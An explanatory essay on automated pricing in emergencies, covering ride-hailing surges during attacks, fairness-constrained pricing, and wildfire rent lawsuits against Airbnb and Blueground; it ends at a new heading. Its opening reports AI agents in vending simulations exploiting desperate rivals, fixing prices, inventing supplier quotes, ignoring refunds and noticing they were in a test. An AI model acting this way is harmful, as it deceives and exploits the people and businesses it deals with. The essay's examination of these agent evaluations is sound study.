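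During an Arena run, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran out of stock and needed to buy from its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!", and sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent, according to *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude World's summary of the company's report. Futurism also reports that the model sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup.

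This is closer to a learned urgency effect than anything in the ride-hailing cases. The model's written output linked the other party's need to the model's own profit, and the instructions did not mention rivals in trouble. But they did tell it to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, a stronger push than most companies would give. Claude World adds that the model referred to "in-game time", so it appears to have recognised that it was in a simulation.

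The size of the markup is weaker evidence than the written reasoning. Wholesalers normally charge more than they paid, and without a price that the same model quoted to a rival with full shelves, it is impossible to tell how much of the 22 to 75 per cent came from urgency. The buyer was also another program short of snacks, and the test did not address whether the model would have treated a frightened person the same way.

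Later models with similar profit goals behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, though less often than its predecessors, and no longer used their other deceptive and domineering tactics. Some of those tactics returned the next month. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, which would let it control the rival's supply.

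TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by August, the newer Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier quotes and ignoring refund requests. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was "basically clean" and won its round by charging less. So models could succeed without exploiting others, and a profit goal alone does not determine how a model pursues it.

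A model's prices also depend on how a company connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could keep prices well above the competitive level when they were given the full history of their own and their rivals' prices and set one price per round. Models that were given only a summary of their own results, and periodically set a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. These experiments did not vary how badly buyers needed the product, but they suggest that knowing the model and its instructions is not enough to predict its prices.

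There is less evidence from real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the company's real-world agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent sold credit for future purchases to a customer at a happy-hour price, and seemed more concerned with the "trust" score the customer had asked it to display. Models have become far more capable since then, so this is weak evidence about what current ones would do.

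### An objective that leaves out the harm

AI researchers use the term reward misspecification for an objective that omits or distorts something its designers care about. The system may then do exactly what its objective rewards and still produce a result the designers do not want. In the two-fare example, the objective includes the extra $167 but not the 72 people who no longer get a ride.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the company wants. If managers would be appalled to learn who was paying $60, they chose the wrong objective, which better engineering can fix. Uber's refunds of surge fares after the 2014 Sydney siege are some evidence of that kind of regret. If the managers would be content, the software is working as intended, and the conflict is between the company and its customers, which better engineering can't resolve.

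A company that wants to change the result can subtract a penalty from the reward. Among riders who ask for a car during a search burst, the $60 fare earns about $14.12 per quote and the $20 fare $13.14, so a penalty of $1 for each $60 quote would bring the fare back to $20. If the signal identified urgent riders perfectly, the gap and the penalty needed to close it would both be $13.33. The company therefore gives up more money per quote by charging urgent riders the lower fare as the software gets better at identifying them.

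People can write the missing consideration into a language model's instructions. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows whether a car needs a minor or a major repair. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. A cheap repair cost the seller 2, a thorough one cost 6, and a solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer.

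Sellers told to look after only their own income tried to cheat buyers when they could. Sellers given no goal did the same, so leaving out a goal did not make the model neutral. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to dislike unequal outcomes, or to care about everyone's total gain, cheating almost disappeared in one-off markets. Over 16 rounds, however, the sellers told to dislike inequality made many more unnecessary thorough repairs. The buyers were vulnerable because they lacked information, not because they were in a hurry, so the experiment supports the general approach more than any particular instruction for emergencies.

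TechRepublic recommends stating explicit limits alongside a profit goal and having a person review price changes above a set size. That review must be able to change the outcome. In the August test, the models could email management to report problems, but every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

### Removing inputs, capping fares and limiting price gaps

Deleting the offending input is the most obvious remedy, but it can fail if another input is also correlated with urgency. Suppose the company removes search bursts from its data and retrains the software, but keeps an input that shows whether the pickup is near a closed metro station. If 75 of the 100 urgent riders and 81 of the 900 calm ones are near such a station, urgent riders make up 48 per cent of that group. This is still above 43 per cent, so the software again learns to charge $60, mostly to the same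 people as before.

Several weak signals together can also replace a strong one. Suppose three inputs are each three times as common among urgent riders as among calm ones, and are otherwise unrelated. If one is present, the chance of urgency rises from 10 to 25 per cent. With two it rises to 50 per cent, and with all three to 75. Deleting one input leaves two, which are still enough for a $60 fare, but deleting two prevents that fare. Removing inputs works only if the remaining ones together cannot push the estimated chance of urgency past the software's threshold.

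A hard cap avoids this problem because it limits the fare whatever the inputs are. With a cap of $22, about 82 per cent of urgent riders accept the highest fare, compared with half at $60. The cap reduces the extra charge from $40 to $2, but the software still responds to urgency, and more readily than before. Given a choice between $20 and $22, it earns more from the higher fare once the chance of urgency exceeds about 7 per cent, because a $2 increase drives away so few calm riders. These results assume there are enough cars for everyone.

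Engineers can build a cap into the list of prices the software chooses from. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, did this in a simulation with four customer groups, and also added fairness to the reward. They based their measure on Jain's index, which is the square of the sum of the groups' average prices, divided by the number of groups times the sum of the squared averages. Equal prices score 1. If calm riders pay $20 and urgent riders pay $60, the score is 80² / (2 × 4,000), or 0.8.

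The index also gives a perfect score if everyone pays $60, so a reward based on it discourages charging one group more than another but does not prevent a high price for all. Maestre and colleagues tried to favour low prices by measuring how far each group's average price falls below the highest allowed price, but equal averages still score 1 at any level below that maximum.

Another approach, from *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025), limits the difference between two groups' prices to a chosen amount. If our company can set any fare, one rider in ten is urgent, and the maximum gap is $10, it would charge calm riders about $21 and urgent riders about $31, instead of $20 and $60.

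Liu and Sun designed their rule for groups such as race or gender, and it compares buyers who are alike in every other recorded respect. If the pickup place and booking time count as legitimate differences between buyers, the software can use them to charge more for urgent trips without breaking the rule. Their method also discourages buyers from misstating their group to get a lower price, by keeping the price gap too small to make lying worthwhile. This works only if buyers study published prices, which people in the middle of an evacuation are unlikely to do.

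*Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Xu, Qiao and Wang, 2022) uses a looser version, in which two groups must face the same average offer and the buyers in each group must pay the same average price. The seller can meet both conditions by drawing prices at random. In one example, the best single price is $1, which earns 50 cents per customer. Offering one group either 62.5 cents or $1, and the other either 70 cents or $1, with carefully chosen probabilities, earns 51 cents while meeting both conditions. A rider who draws the high price on the night of a flood does not benefit from the equal averages.

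These rules all compare groups of buyers buying from the same seller over the same period. When a wildfire threatens a whole town, almost everyone there belongs to the urgent group, so the software can charge them all $60 without creating a price gap between groups. A rule limiting the price to 10 per cent above the ordinary fare for the same trip would still apply. If that fare was $20 the week before, the software could charge at most $22.

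## Ride-hailing fares during attacks and storms

Ride-hailing companies limit fares in emergencies, but usually only after their software has raised them. In several well-known cases, fares jumped, riders complained publicly, staff overrode the software, and the company issued refunds. Much of this pattern results from how the software calculates fares.

### From a count of requests to a fare

Uber's software starts by dividing a city into zones. The zones were hand-drawn when Chen and colleagues mapped them in 2015, but Uber later switched to hexagons. In Houston in the spring of 2017, each hexagon was about 400 metres across, according to Castillo, and all the city's multipliers changed together about every two minutes.

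For each hexagon, the software then collects recent trips and the status of riders and drivers. *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* (2021), a paper by the company's engineers, describes these records streaming into a "complex machine-learning based algorithm" that calculates one multiplier per hexagon. The system ignores records that arrive too late for their time window, because Uber prefers an up-to-date multiplier to a perfectly consistent one.

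Software may have learned part of Uber's pricing policy from data, but that does not mean it learned to charge frightened people more. A model that only forecasts how many drivers will be free in five minutes would also count as machine learning, and Uber has not published what it trains the algorithm to do.

The last step is to multiply the usual fare by the surge multiplier. In 2015 UberX, Uber's standard service, charged $2.15 a mile and 40 cents a minute in New York, according to *Mining Open Datasets for Transparency in Taxi Transport in Metropolitan Environments* (2015). At those rates, a five-mile ride lasting 20 minutes cost $18.75, excluding any fixed charges. With a multiplier of 2.1, it would have cost $39.38.

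Multipliers above 1 are common. In Houston, about 22 per cent of riders who opened the app saw one, but it was usually below 2 and rarely above 3.

Lyft has published more of the mathematics. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) describes a model that includes Lyft's fare multiplier, Prime Time. The model estimates what share of the people looking at the app will request a ride at each multiplier. It then searches for the multipliers that maximise expected fares across the city while keeping expected requests around every location no higher than the number of idle drivers minus a small reserve. Without the reserve, the software would have to send drivers to distant riders, and the long pickups would tie up even more cars.

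The fares in this objective leave out the Prime Time markup, so a higher multiplier reduces the number of rides without adding to the objective. The model therefore picks the lowest multipliers that satisfy the condition. In the earlier example with 60 cars and 100 frightened riders, this approach (ignoring the reserve) would give a fare of $48, which just fills the cars, instead of the revenue-maximising $60. But Lyft built the model to decide where to send drivers, and the separate service that sets Prime Time may work differently.

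Urgency would still push the multiplier up, because a higher fare deters fewer people when they urgently need a ride. Suppose 180 people would request a ride at the normal fare, 100 drivers are idle, and the software keeps ten of them in reserve. It then has to cut requests to 90. If each 0.5 added to the multiplier halves requests, the multiplier has to be 1.5. If people are fleeing danger and it takes an increase of 1.0 to halve requests, the multiplier has to be 2.0.

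Ong and colleagues base the response curve on observed data, which presumably come almost entirely from ordinary days. The software would therefore choose 1.5 at first and receive about 127 requests for its 90 available drivers. Whether it went on to 2.0 would depend on how quickly it corrected the curve.

Riders can no longer see most of this. Castillo notes that Uber's app showed them the multiplier until mid-2016 and a fare in dollars after that, so a rider who sees $39 can't easily tell how much of it is surge. The fare can also depend on other inputs that riders can't see. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for the same trip.

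Uber later changed how it pays drivers during surges too. Under the old system, a driver's surge pay grew with the length of the trip. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019), a study that informed Uber's new design, showed that drivers could earn more by refusing short trips during a surge. Such refusals could make it harder for someone to get a short ride away from an attack. The new system adds a flat sum, such as $7.80, to the driver's pay for most trips. It also loosens the link between what a rider pays and what a driver earns, which Uber had already broken manually in two emergencies.

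### Sandy, Sydney, London and Brooklyn

Hurricane Sandy reached New York on 29 October 2012 and flooded the subway. Surge pricing doubled Uber's fares, according to HuffPost. The company had tweeted the night before the storm that surge would be on. That Wednesday, Uber defended the higher fares to an angry customer, then reversed its position about half an hour later. It went back to charging riders the normal fare but kept paying drivers double.

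That cost Uber more than $100,000 in a single day, according to the company's own account, *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update* (Casabian, 2012). Casabian wrote that Uber could not continue "without breaking the bank" and announced that surge pricing would return. Skift's *Two travel startup darlings get good PR for Sandy response* (2012) reported that Uber was going back to it by late Thursday morning. Uber waived its fees for the rest of the emergency, so the whole fare went to the driver. Chen and colleagues write that Uber also refunded rides, but Casabian's post mentions only the waiver.

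In Sydney on 15 December 2014, a gunman took 17 people hostage in a café, and fares out of the city centre reportedly rose to four times the normal rate. Uber said on its local Twitter account that it was concerned and that fares had gone up to bring out more drivers. Forty minutes later, according to Travel Weekly, it announced on the same account that rides out of the centre would be free and that drivers would still receive higher pay. Uber refunded the earlier surge fares and apologised the following week. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Uber 'Truly Sorry' for Hiking Prices During Sydney Siege* (2014), the company said that not stopping surge pricing immediately was "the wrong decision".

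The first tweet shows that somebody at Uber defended the fares while knowing about the siege. An algorithm raised the price, but people at the company let it stand for at least 40 minutes, as they did during the half-hour in New York.

Uber's response to the London Bridge attack of 3 June 2017 is harder to reconstruct. Police killed the three attackers within eight minutes of the first emergency call, but surge pricing lasted longer. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) reports that one rider complained of a fare 2.1 times the normal one. Tom Elvidge, Uber's London manager, said the company suspended surge pricing at about 10:50 p.m., which John describes as nearly an hour after the attack began. In the company's official statement, *London Bridge Attack* (Elvidge, 2017), he says Uber did so "immediately" on hearing the news, first around the attack and then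 across central London.

Both accounts can be true if Uber heard the news late. Harvard Business Review reported 43 minutes of surge pricing, which is also consistent with a late response because the attack began a few minutes after ten. The size of the increase is less certain. A fare 2.1 times the normal one is 110 per cent higher, but Harvard Business Review gave an increase of more than 200 per cent. Other fares may have risen more than the one that rider saw, or someone may have confused 210 per cent *of* the normal fare with a rise of 210 per cent. Uber made rides from the affected area free.

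On 12 April 2022, a gunman shot ten people at a subway station in Brooklyn. Davalos (2022) reports in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* that fares on Uber and Lyft spiked after the city sent emergency alerts telling people to avoid the area. Both companies turned off surge pricing in the neighbourhood, and Uber capped prices across the city. Uber promised to refund "unintended charges", while Lyft said it was adjusting fares for certain riders who had paid Prime Time prices. The two companies run separate software, so the problem probably comes from surge pricing in general rather than one firm's code.

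Nobody outside the companies has the counts of ride requests and free drivers needed to tell how much of the fare increases in these four cases came from a shortage of drivers and how much from riders' urgency. The same is true of the most recent public example, the surge in Kyiv taxi fares that led to the October 2026 cap.

### Why an attack produces the same fare as a concert

A surge algorithm of the kind that Uber and Lyft describe receives data about riders, drivers and trips. After a concert or an explosion, many people in a small area open the app at once. The simple division rule described earlier does not distinguish between the two crowds, or between reasons for a shortage of drivers. If a bomb goes off and ten of 50 free drivers leave to escape danger, 72 requests produce the same multiplier of 1.8 that took 90 requests after the concert.

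Other data could help an algorithm distinguish an attack from an ordinary rise in demand. After an attack, many drivers might log off, police might close roads, and nearly all trips might head away from one point. Chen and colleagues found that Uber's patent application for surge pricing lists weather and road traffic as possible inputs. But an algorithm trained on past data would have very few attacks to learn from, compared with thousands of concerts and rainy Friday evenings.

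Most surges in San Francisco and Manhattan lasted less than five minutes, so a spike in the multiplier is a poor alarm for emergencies. If staff investigated every spike, most would end before they finished checking.

Even if an algorithm learned to recognise attacks reliably, that alone would not lower the fare. If its objective were revenue, it would use this new and very accurate signal of riders' urgency to charge more. Recognising an attack protects riders only if someone has also written a rule that limits the fare during one.

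### Why the off switch is late

For now, Uber relies mostly on people to apply that rule. It says it runs four regional security centres around the clock. When a centre determines that a major emergency may have occurred, it assesses the situation and may immediately cap prices in the area. The company reviews charges afterwards and works to refund those it did not intend.

This procedure is better than waiting for angry tweets, but fares can still rise before staff intervene. People near an attack open the app within seconds, and at the pace Uber used in Houston, the multiplier can respond within about two minutes. Staff must first hear about the attack, and early reports are often vague or wrong. They must then decide whether it is serious enough to act on and how large an area to cover. Over 43 minutes, software that updates every two minutes can set about 21 new multipliers. Fares spiked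 in Brooklyn even though Uber already had a centre operating 24 hours a day.

Choosing the area takes judgement because people move. Someone who runs half a mile from an attack crosses two of Houston's hexagons, and fares rise wherever the crowd goes. That may be why Uber widened its suspension to all of central London and capped prices throughout New York.

Staff also have to decide which events count as emergencies. *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016) reports that fares nearly doubled after a bomb exploded in the Chelsea district of New York in September 2016. Uber said it removed the increase almost immediately after learning of the explosion, and it appeared to be refunding riders. In January 2017 it turned off surge pricing around John F. Kennedy Airport during a protest, after a taxi drivers' stoppage there had ended, although nobody was fleeing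 danger. Fortune (2017) points out that high fares could have led people to accuse Uber of suppressing the protest or profiting from it. A company that overrides its software partly to protect its reputation may act more slowly when an emergency attracts less attention.

Refunds return the money to riders who paid 2.1 times the normal fare, but they don't help people who saw that fare and set off on foot. Uber may be able to count these people. Castillo notes that in March 2017, about eleven weeks before the London Bridge attack, the company began recording riders who opened the app without requesting a trip. A published count would be a better measure of the effect of emergency surge pricing than the total value of the refunds.

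When riders stopped paying the surcharge in Sydney and after Hurricane Sandy, Uber paid it to drivers itself. Lyft funds its newer driver bonuses from riders' Prime Time payments, so switching off Prime Time would also cut off the money for the bonuses unless Lyft added its own.

A limit that is always on would avoid the delay. For example, software could cap every multiplier at 1.5 until a person approved a higher one. This would protect riders as soon as an attack began, even if staff never heard about it. But the cap would also apply after every concert, when more people would want a car at 1.5 times the normal fare than there were cars available, so the company would have to ration rides by waiting time or luck.

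### The 2014 New York agreement

In July 2014, after complaints about fares during Sandy, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, reached an agreement with Uber that applied the state's price-gouging law to surge pricing during "abnormal disruptions of the market". According to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*, these included extreme weather, power shortages, strikes, civil disorder and war, when they led to a state of emergency. Snyder (2014), in *Emergency in New York?*, points out that Uber could still use ordinary surge pricing on nights such as New Year's Eve.

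According to Mondaq's *State AGs In The News* (2014), Uber had to keep its prices during a disruption within the range it had charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. The natural way to apply this is to take the highest multiplier from each of the 60 days, drop the top three, and use the next highest as the cap.

Suppose the five highest daily multipliers were 6.0 on New Year's Eve, 4.2 after a stadium concert, 3.8 on a wet Friday, and 3.1 and 2.9 on two ordinary Saturdays. Excluding the first three leaves a cap of 3.1. A ride that normally costs $20 could then cost up to $62 in the emergency, compared with $120 without the exclusions. Without the words "on different days", New Year's Eve alone might use up all three exclusions, with multipliers of 6.0, 5.9 and 5.8.

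This formula removes extreme prices but does little to remove an urgency effect. In the earlier example with 60 cars, fear alone raised the best fare from $20 to $60, which is three times the normal fare, so a cap of 3.1 times would not change it. When there was also a crowd, the best fare was $96. The cap would cut it to $62, and 145 people would then want the 60 cars.

The cap also depends on the company's recent prices. If the fourth-highest day had reached only 1.7, Uber could charge at most $34 for the same $20 ride. Four days of heavy surge pricing within two months are therefore enough to raise the limit for the next emergency. New York's standard, based on what riders had recently paid at busy times, may be reasonable for a snowstorm but is a strange way to set the limit after a bombing.

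Under the agreement, Uber capped its multiplier at 2.8 before a blizzard in January 2015, according to Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*. It also promised its share of the fares to the American Red Cross, but people still complained, as Primack (2015) reported in *Uber caps surge pricing during blizzard, but people still complain*.

A year later, during Winter Storm Jonas, fares were capped at 3.5 times the normal rate for UberX and 2.8 times for the more expensive Uber Black. A UberX ride that normally cost $20 could still cost $70. Hahn reports in *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing* that the caps applied from 8 a.m. on the Saturday until the mayor declared the snow emergency over. If the 60-day formula produced the UberX cap, UberX must have charged at least 3.5 times the normal rate on four or more days since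 late November.

The fares reported in two of the attacks were within all of these caps. The Chelsea bombing happened in New York while the agreement was in force, but the fare was just under twice the normal one. In London it was 2.1 times. Of the attack fares with a known multiplier, only Sydney's, at about four, would have broken the limit. The Chelsea and London fares came down because Uber chose to go further than a formula of this kind required.

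Storms also suit the agreement because they can be forecast. Uber could announce the 2015 cap on the day of the blizzard, and in 2016 it could name a starting hour. An attack comes without warning and may be over before any official declares an emergency. The agreement also ran for only three years, according to Vaughan in *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. By its original terms, it had therefore expired well before the Brooklyn shooting. Uber had said it would adopt a similar policy nationwide.

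### Transport failures in New South Wales

In New South Wales, Australia, Uber says that the state's transport agency, Transport for NSW, used to alert it to problems across Sydney's network. Uber could then lower surge pricing sooner than if it had to discover the disruption itself. From Uber's description, this seems to have been a working arrangement for sharing information that did not set a maximum fare.

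In March 2023, a communications fault stopped trains across Sydney in the middle of the afternoon. As people left work and school, the fare from the city centre to the outer suburb of Mount Annan reached 500 Australian dollars, according to Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage*. A ride from North Sydney to the Sutherland Shire cost 280 dollars. The state's transport minister said he was "absolutely disgusted". Uber replied that this time it had received no warning of a complete outage.

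Once its staff found out, the company lowered surge pricing but did not remove it, saying it still wanted to encourage drivers to come out. It promised riders automatic refunds within 48 hours for anything they had paid above the new cap. During the 2014 siege, by contrast, rides out of the city centre had been free. Stranded commuters were in less danger than people near a gunman, but they had also lost their usual way home, and that was enough to raise fares even without fear.

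An alert from a transport agency can shorten the delay only if someone remembers to send it and someone at the company acts on it. Kyiv's 2026 cap does not depend on anyone remembering to send a separate alert, because the limit is tied to the air-raid alert, which taxi companies receive when the rest of the city does.

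## Rental homes, airline seats and online goods after disasters

Rental homes, airline seats and goods sold online can also cost far more after a disaster, but the software that prices them works differently from surge pricing. Rental software may raise the price of a home because many people are searching for one. An airline's cheap seats may sell out, leaving only expensive ones even though no fare has changed. An online seller's software may follow a rival's price upwards after cheaper shops run out of stock.

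### How Airbnb's Smart Pricing suggests a price

Airbnb hosts can price their homes by hand or turn on Smart Pricing, a tool the company launched in November 2015. The host sets a minimum and maximum price, and the tool applies Airbnb's recommended price within those limits (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, 2020).

Airbnb's engineers tried building such a tool to pick the price with the highest predicted revenue, as in the earlier hotel example. In live tests, it often failed to maximise hosts' revenue because no two homes are alike and the software could not estimate demand for one home on one night accurately enough. Peng Ye and other Airbnb engineers described their alternative in a 2018 paper, which acolyer summarises in *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing*.

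Their first model predicts the chance that someone will book a home on a given night. Its inputs include the home's features, its price, the number of days left before the stay, the number of available homes in the neighbourhood, and how often people search, view listings and contact hosts. A second model turns that prediction into a suggested price. In simplified form, its formula is:

suggested price = host's price × [1 + a(q − b)]

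Here q is the predicted chance of a booking, and b is the chance at which the software leaves the host's price unchanged. The number a controls how fast the price changes with q. The full formula also uses a demand score for groups of similar homes, and a last step adjusts the result for special events and the host's goals.

Suppose a host charges $200 for a home. The software suggests $200 if the chance of a booking is 40 per cent, and $240 if it is 80 per cent. When thousands of people flee a fire, searches jump and the available homes fill up, so a model of this kind would predict more bookings and suggest higher prices, whether in response to scarcity, urgency or both.

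Airbnb's software learned part of this policy. It fits separate values of a and b for each of more than four million listings, giving the most weight to recent bookings. Training penalizes suggestions below what a guest paid, or above a price at which a home stayed empty. If a guest booked a night at $200, a suggestion of $180 counts as an error, while one slightly above $200 does not. When trained on a week of bookings by evacuees, the software could therefore raise its suggestions without penalty. The software learned how strongly to respond to demand, but engineers chose the inputs and the shape of the formula, including the rule that prices rise with the chance of a booking.

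Airbnb's help page *Kas ir viedā cenu noteikšana?* lists "how many people are searching certain dates" in the area among hundreds of pricing factors, and this one is close to a signal of urgency. Airbnb added this kind of responsiveness deliberately. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Secret of Airbnb's Pricing Algorithm*, the company's first price tips, from 2013, were not based on how many other people were booking, and its developers began to change that in mid-2014.

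The price of a home with few bookings of its own can still change quickly. In a patent that Airbnb applied for in December 2018, Ye and Yang describe combining a prediction for a whole cluster of listings with one for the individual listing. If Smart Pricing uses this method, a spare room that nobody has booked for a month could become more expensive because similar rooms across the city are filling up.

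A tool that advises many hosts at once also weakens the competition between them. In one of the experiments that Holtz and colleagues ran on Airbnb, listings with higher guest fees lost bookings, but the researchers estimated that about a third of the apparent loss came from guests moving to cheaper listings. A host who raises prices alone therefore loses more bookings than one whose neighbours raise theirs too. Airbnb designed its suggestions to serve each host's own aims, not to coordinate hosts, but prices can still rise together when a fire pushes up the demand signals for a whole city. The experiment took place in ordinary conditions, and guests with nowhere else to sleep would presumably be even less able to shop around.

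### Ten days in Los Angeles

In January 2025, wildfires in and around Los Angeles killed at least 31 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes. California's governor declared a state of emergency on 7 January, which made it illegal to raise the price of housing and other essentials by more than 10 per cent. Airbnb turned off Smart Pricing in Los Angeles and Ventura counties around 17 January, according to *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* (Lane, 2026), an article for short-term rental owners that describes the city's legal complaint.

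Airbnb's Smart Pricing kept running for ten days before Airbnb turned it off, much longer than the 43 minutes that Uber's software surged after the London Bridge attack. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) states that Smart Pricing updates prices daily, so it could have raised a home's price about ten times in that period.

Airbnb's *Smart Pricing during disasters and emergencies* says that the company may turn Smart Pricing off, even for homes outside the affected area, to "prevent extreme price changes" and comply with local laws. Prices then stop adjusting automatically, but hosts can still change them by hand. On that page, Airbnb does not promise to return prices to their earlier level. If nobody lowers the price, a home that went from $200 to $240 in the first ten days could stay at $240.

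In July 2025 the city alleged that "at least two thousand—and possibly more than three thousand" homes were priced above the limit between 7 and 17 January, Stempel reported for Reuters. According to Lane, the later figure of at least 2,600 is the number of listings above the limit as of 3 March, more than six weeks after Airbnb turned the tool off.

That date makes it harder to say what Smart Pricing did. Some of the 2,600 prices may have been left over from January, and hosts may have set others by hand. The share of hosts who use the tool may also be small. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* estimates it at 16.7 per cent, but only indirectly, by counting hosts who ran low-priced listings and changed their prices daily. If Los Angeles was similar, five out of six hosts were setting prices some other way.

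People raised rents without Airbnb's help. The city had sent more than 250 warning letters to owners, landlords and property managers by 3 February 2025, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Civil Suit and Criminal Charges* (2025). It also charged a homeowner and an estate agent over a 38 per cent rent increase. A court dismissed that case in May 2026 after both completed a diversion programme.

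Airbnb's records could largely settle whether Smart Pricing drove the increases. If it did, prices for homes that used it should have risen faster than prices for similar homes priced by hand until about 17 January, and the gap should then have stopped growing. This pattern would not show that the software was raising prices because people were desperate, since a shortage of homes would produce it too.

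### The city's lawsuit against Airbnb

Los Angeles filed *People v. Airbnb* on 16 July 2025. The city is seeking a court order against illegal rents, refunds for the people who paid them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Lawsuit Against Airbnb* (2025) estimates the company's share of the city's short-term rental market at 80 per cent. If a court counted one violation for each of 2,600 listings, the maximum penalty would be $6.5 million, or about 0.06 per cent of Airbnb's 2024 revenue of $11.1 billion. A court could count violations differently, and any refunds would be in addition to the penalty.

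The central dispute is over who set the prices. The city alleges that Airbnb sets, adjusts and advertises the price of a home whenever Smart Pricing is on. Airbnb replies that hosts set their own prices. At a hearing on 22 June 2026, its lawyer argued that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an "optional" tool (Varona, 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*).

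Airbnb's own researchers describe its business in the same way. In *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, Wu and Schmierer (2026) write that "Airbnb does not set the prices that guests pay" and that it charges a percentage of each booking as a fee. Airbnb therefore earns more from a booking when the host charges more. They also explain how the company measures guests' price elasticity to improve its pricing tools for hosts. A host decides whether to use Smart Pricing and sets the limits, while Airbnb decides how the price moves between them, so each has some control over the price.

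Airbnb says it acted to keep prices down. Hosts who try to charge more than 10 per cent above their earlier rates see an error message, a spokesperson told LAist (*LA sues Airbnb, accusing rental platform of price gouging after January fires*). In January 2025 California's attorney general said of Airbnb, "they're doing the right thing". Los Angeles accepts that Airbnb later took steps to curb gouging but alleged in July 2025 that illegal prices were still appearing. The error message would stop a new increase but would not necessarily reverse an earlier one.

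In June 2026 Judge Robert Broadbelt refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to Stempel's *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*, Broadbelt ruled that the case could continue even if hosts set the prices, because the city alleged that Airbnb advertised those prices and charged for the rentals. Lane reports that the judge also treated Airbnb's ability to turn off Smart Pricing as support for the claim that it controls prices. He also let stand a separate claim that Airbnb misled guests by describing hosts and locations as "verified".

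At this stage a judge decides only whether the conduct the city alleges would break the law if it happened. Nobody has yet found that Airbnb overcharged anyone, and the company calls the allegations inaccurate. Under this reasoning, the city might also win without proving anything about the algorithm. If advertising an illegal price and charging for the stay is enough to break the law, a court may never need to decide whether software or a host chose that price.

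According to Lane, by early December 2026 the case had reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The city could ask for records of which homes used Smart Pricing and what prices the tool suggested each day. If made public, those records would be much better evidence about automated pricing in a disaster than anything now available.

### Blueground's settlement

Blueground rents out furnished apartments, usually for a month or more, and sets the rents itself, so the argument about hosts doesn't apply. Its pricing guide tells customers that "algorithmic software" determines the optimal price from the season, availability, length of stay and other factors.

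Los Angeles sued the company on 3 February 2025. Its complaint relied on rents advertised on the property site Zillow, including these four:

| Apartment | Rent in late December | Later rent | Date in January | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Spring Street, first unit | $2,000 | $3,120 | 7th | 56% |
| South Spring Street, second unit | $4,140 | $5,400 | 10th | 30.4% |
| North Hollywood | $3,980 | $4,800 | 10th | 20.6% |
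| Valley Village | $4,370 | $4,940 | 13th | 13% |

The complaint suggested that Blueground's software may have played a role, according to The Real Deal's *Blueground charged with price-gauging LA short-term rentals* (2025). Blueground denied breaking the law. It said the Zillow rates were for dates outside the state of emergency, many of them in the peak travel season, according to Insurance Journal's *Startup Accused of Gouging LA Fire Victims on Rent* (2025).

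This defence is more plausible than it may sound. Until a customer enters dates, Blueground's website shows the best available price for an apartment. The actual rent depends on when the stay begins and how long it lasts. Suppose an apartment costs $2,000 a month in January and $3,100 in July. If someone books the cheaper months, the advertised price can jump by 55 per cent even though the rent for July has not changed. A fair comparison needs prices for the same apartment, dates and length of stay, and two Zillow prices may not meet those conditions.

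The timing of the largest increase also leaves its cause unclear. The advertised rent reached $3,120 on the day the fires broke out, which left very little time for evacuees' searches to affect it. Three days later it fell to $2,730, still 36.5 per cent above the December figure. Software could have made both changes, or an employee could have lowered the rent after hearing about the legal limit.

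Blueground settled in May 2026, agreeing to pay $1.2 million in penalties and to refund tenants who had paid more than the law allowed, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026). The penalty is roughly $6,000 for each of the company's 200 or so apartments in the city. A court order now bars the company from price gouging for five years and requires it to take precautions in future emergencies, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2026).

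Blueground settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Daily Journal's *Blueground to pay $1.2 million, refund tenants in LA wildfire rent-gouging settlement* (2026). Its prices generally come from an algorithm, but no court has decided whether the algorithm produced these increases, or why.

### How a plane ticket gets dearer when no fare has changed

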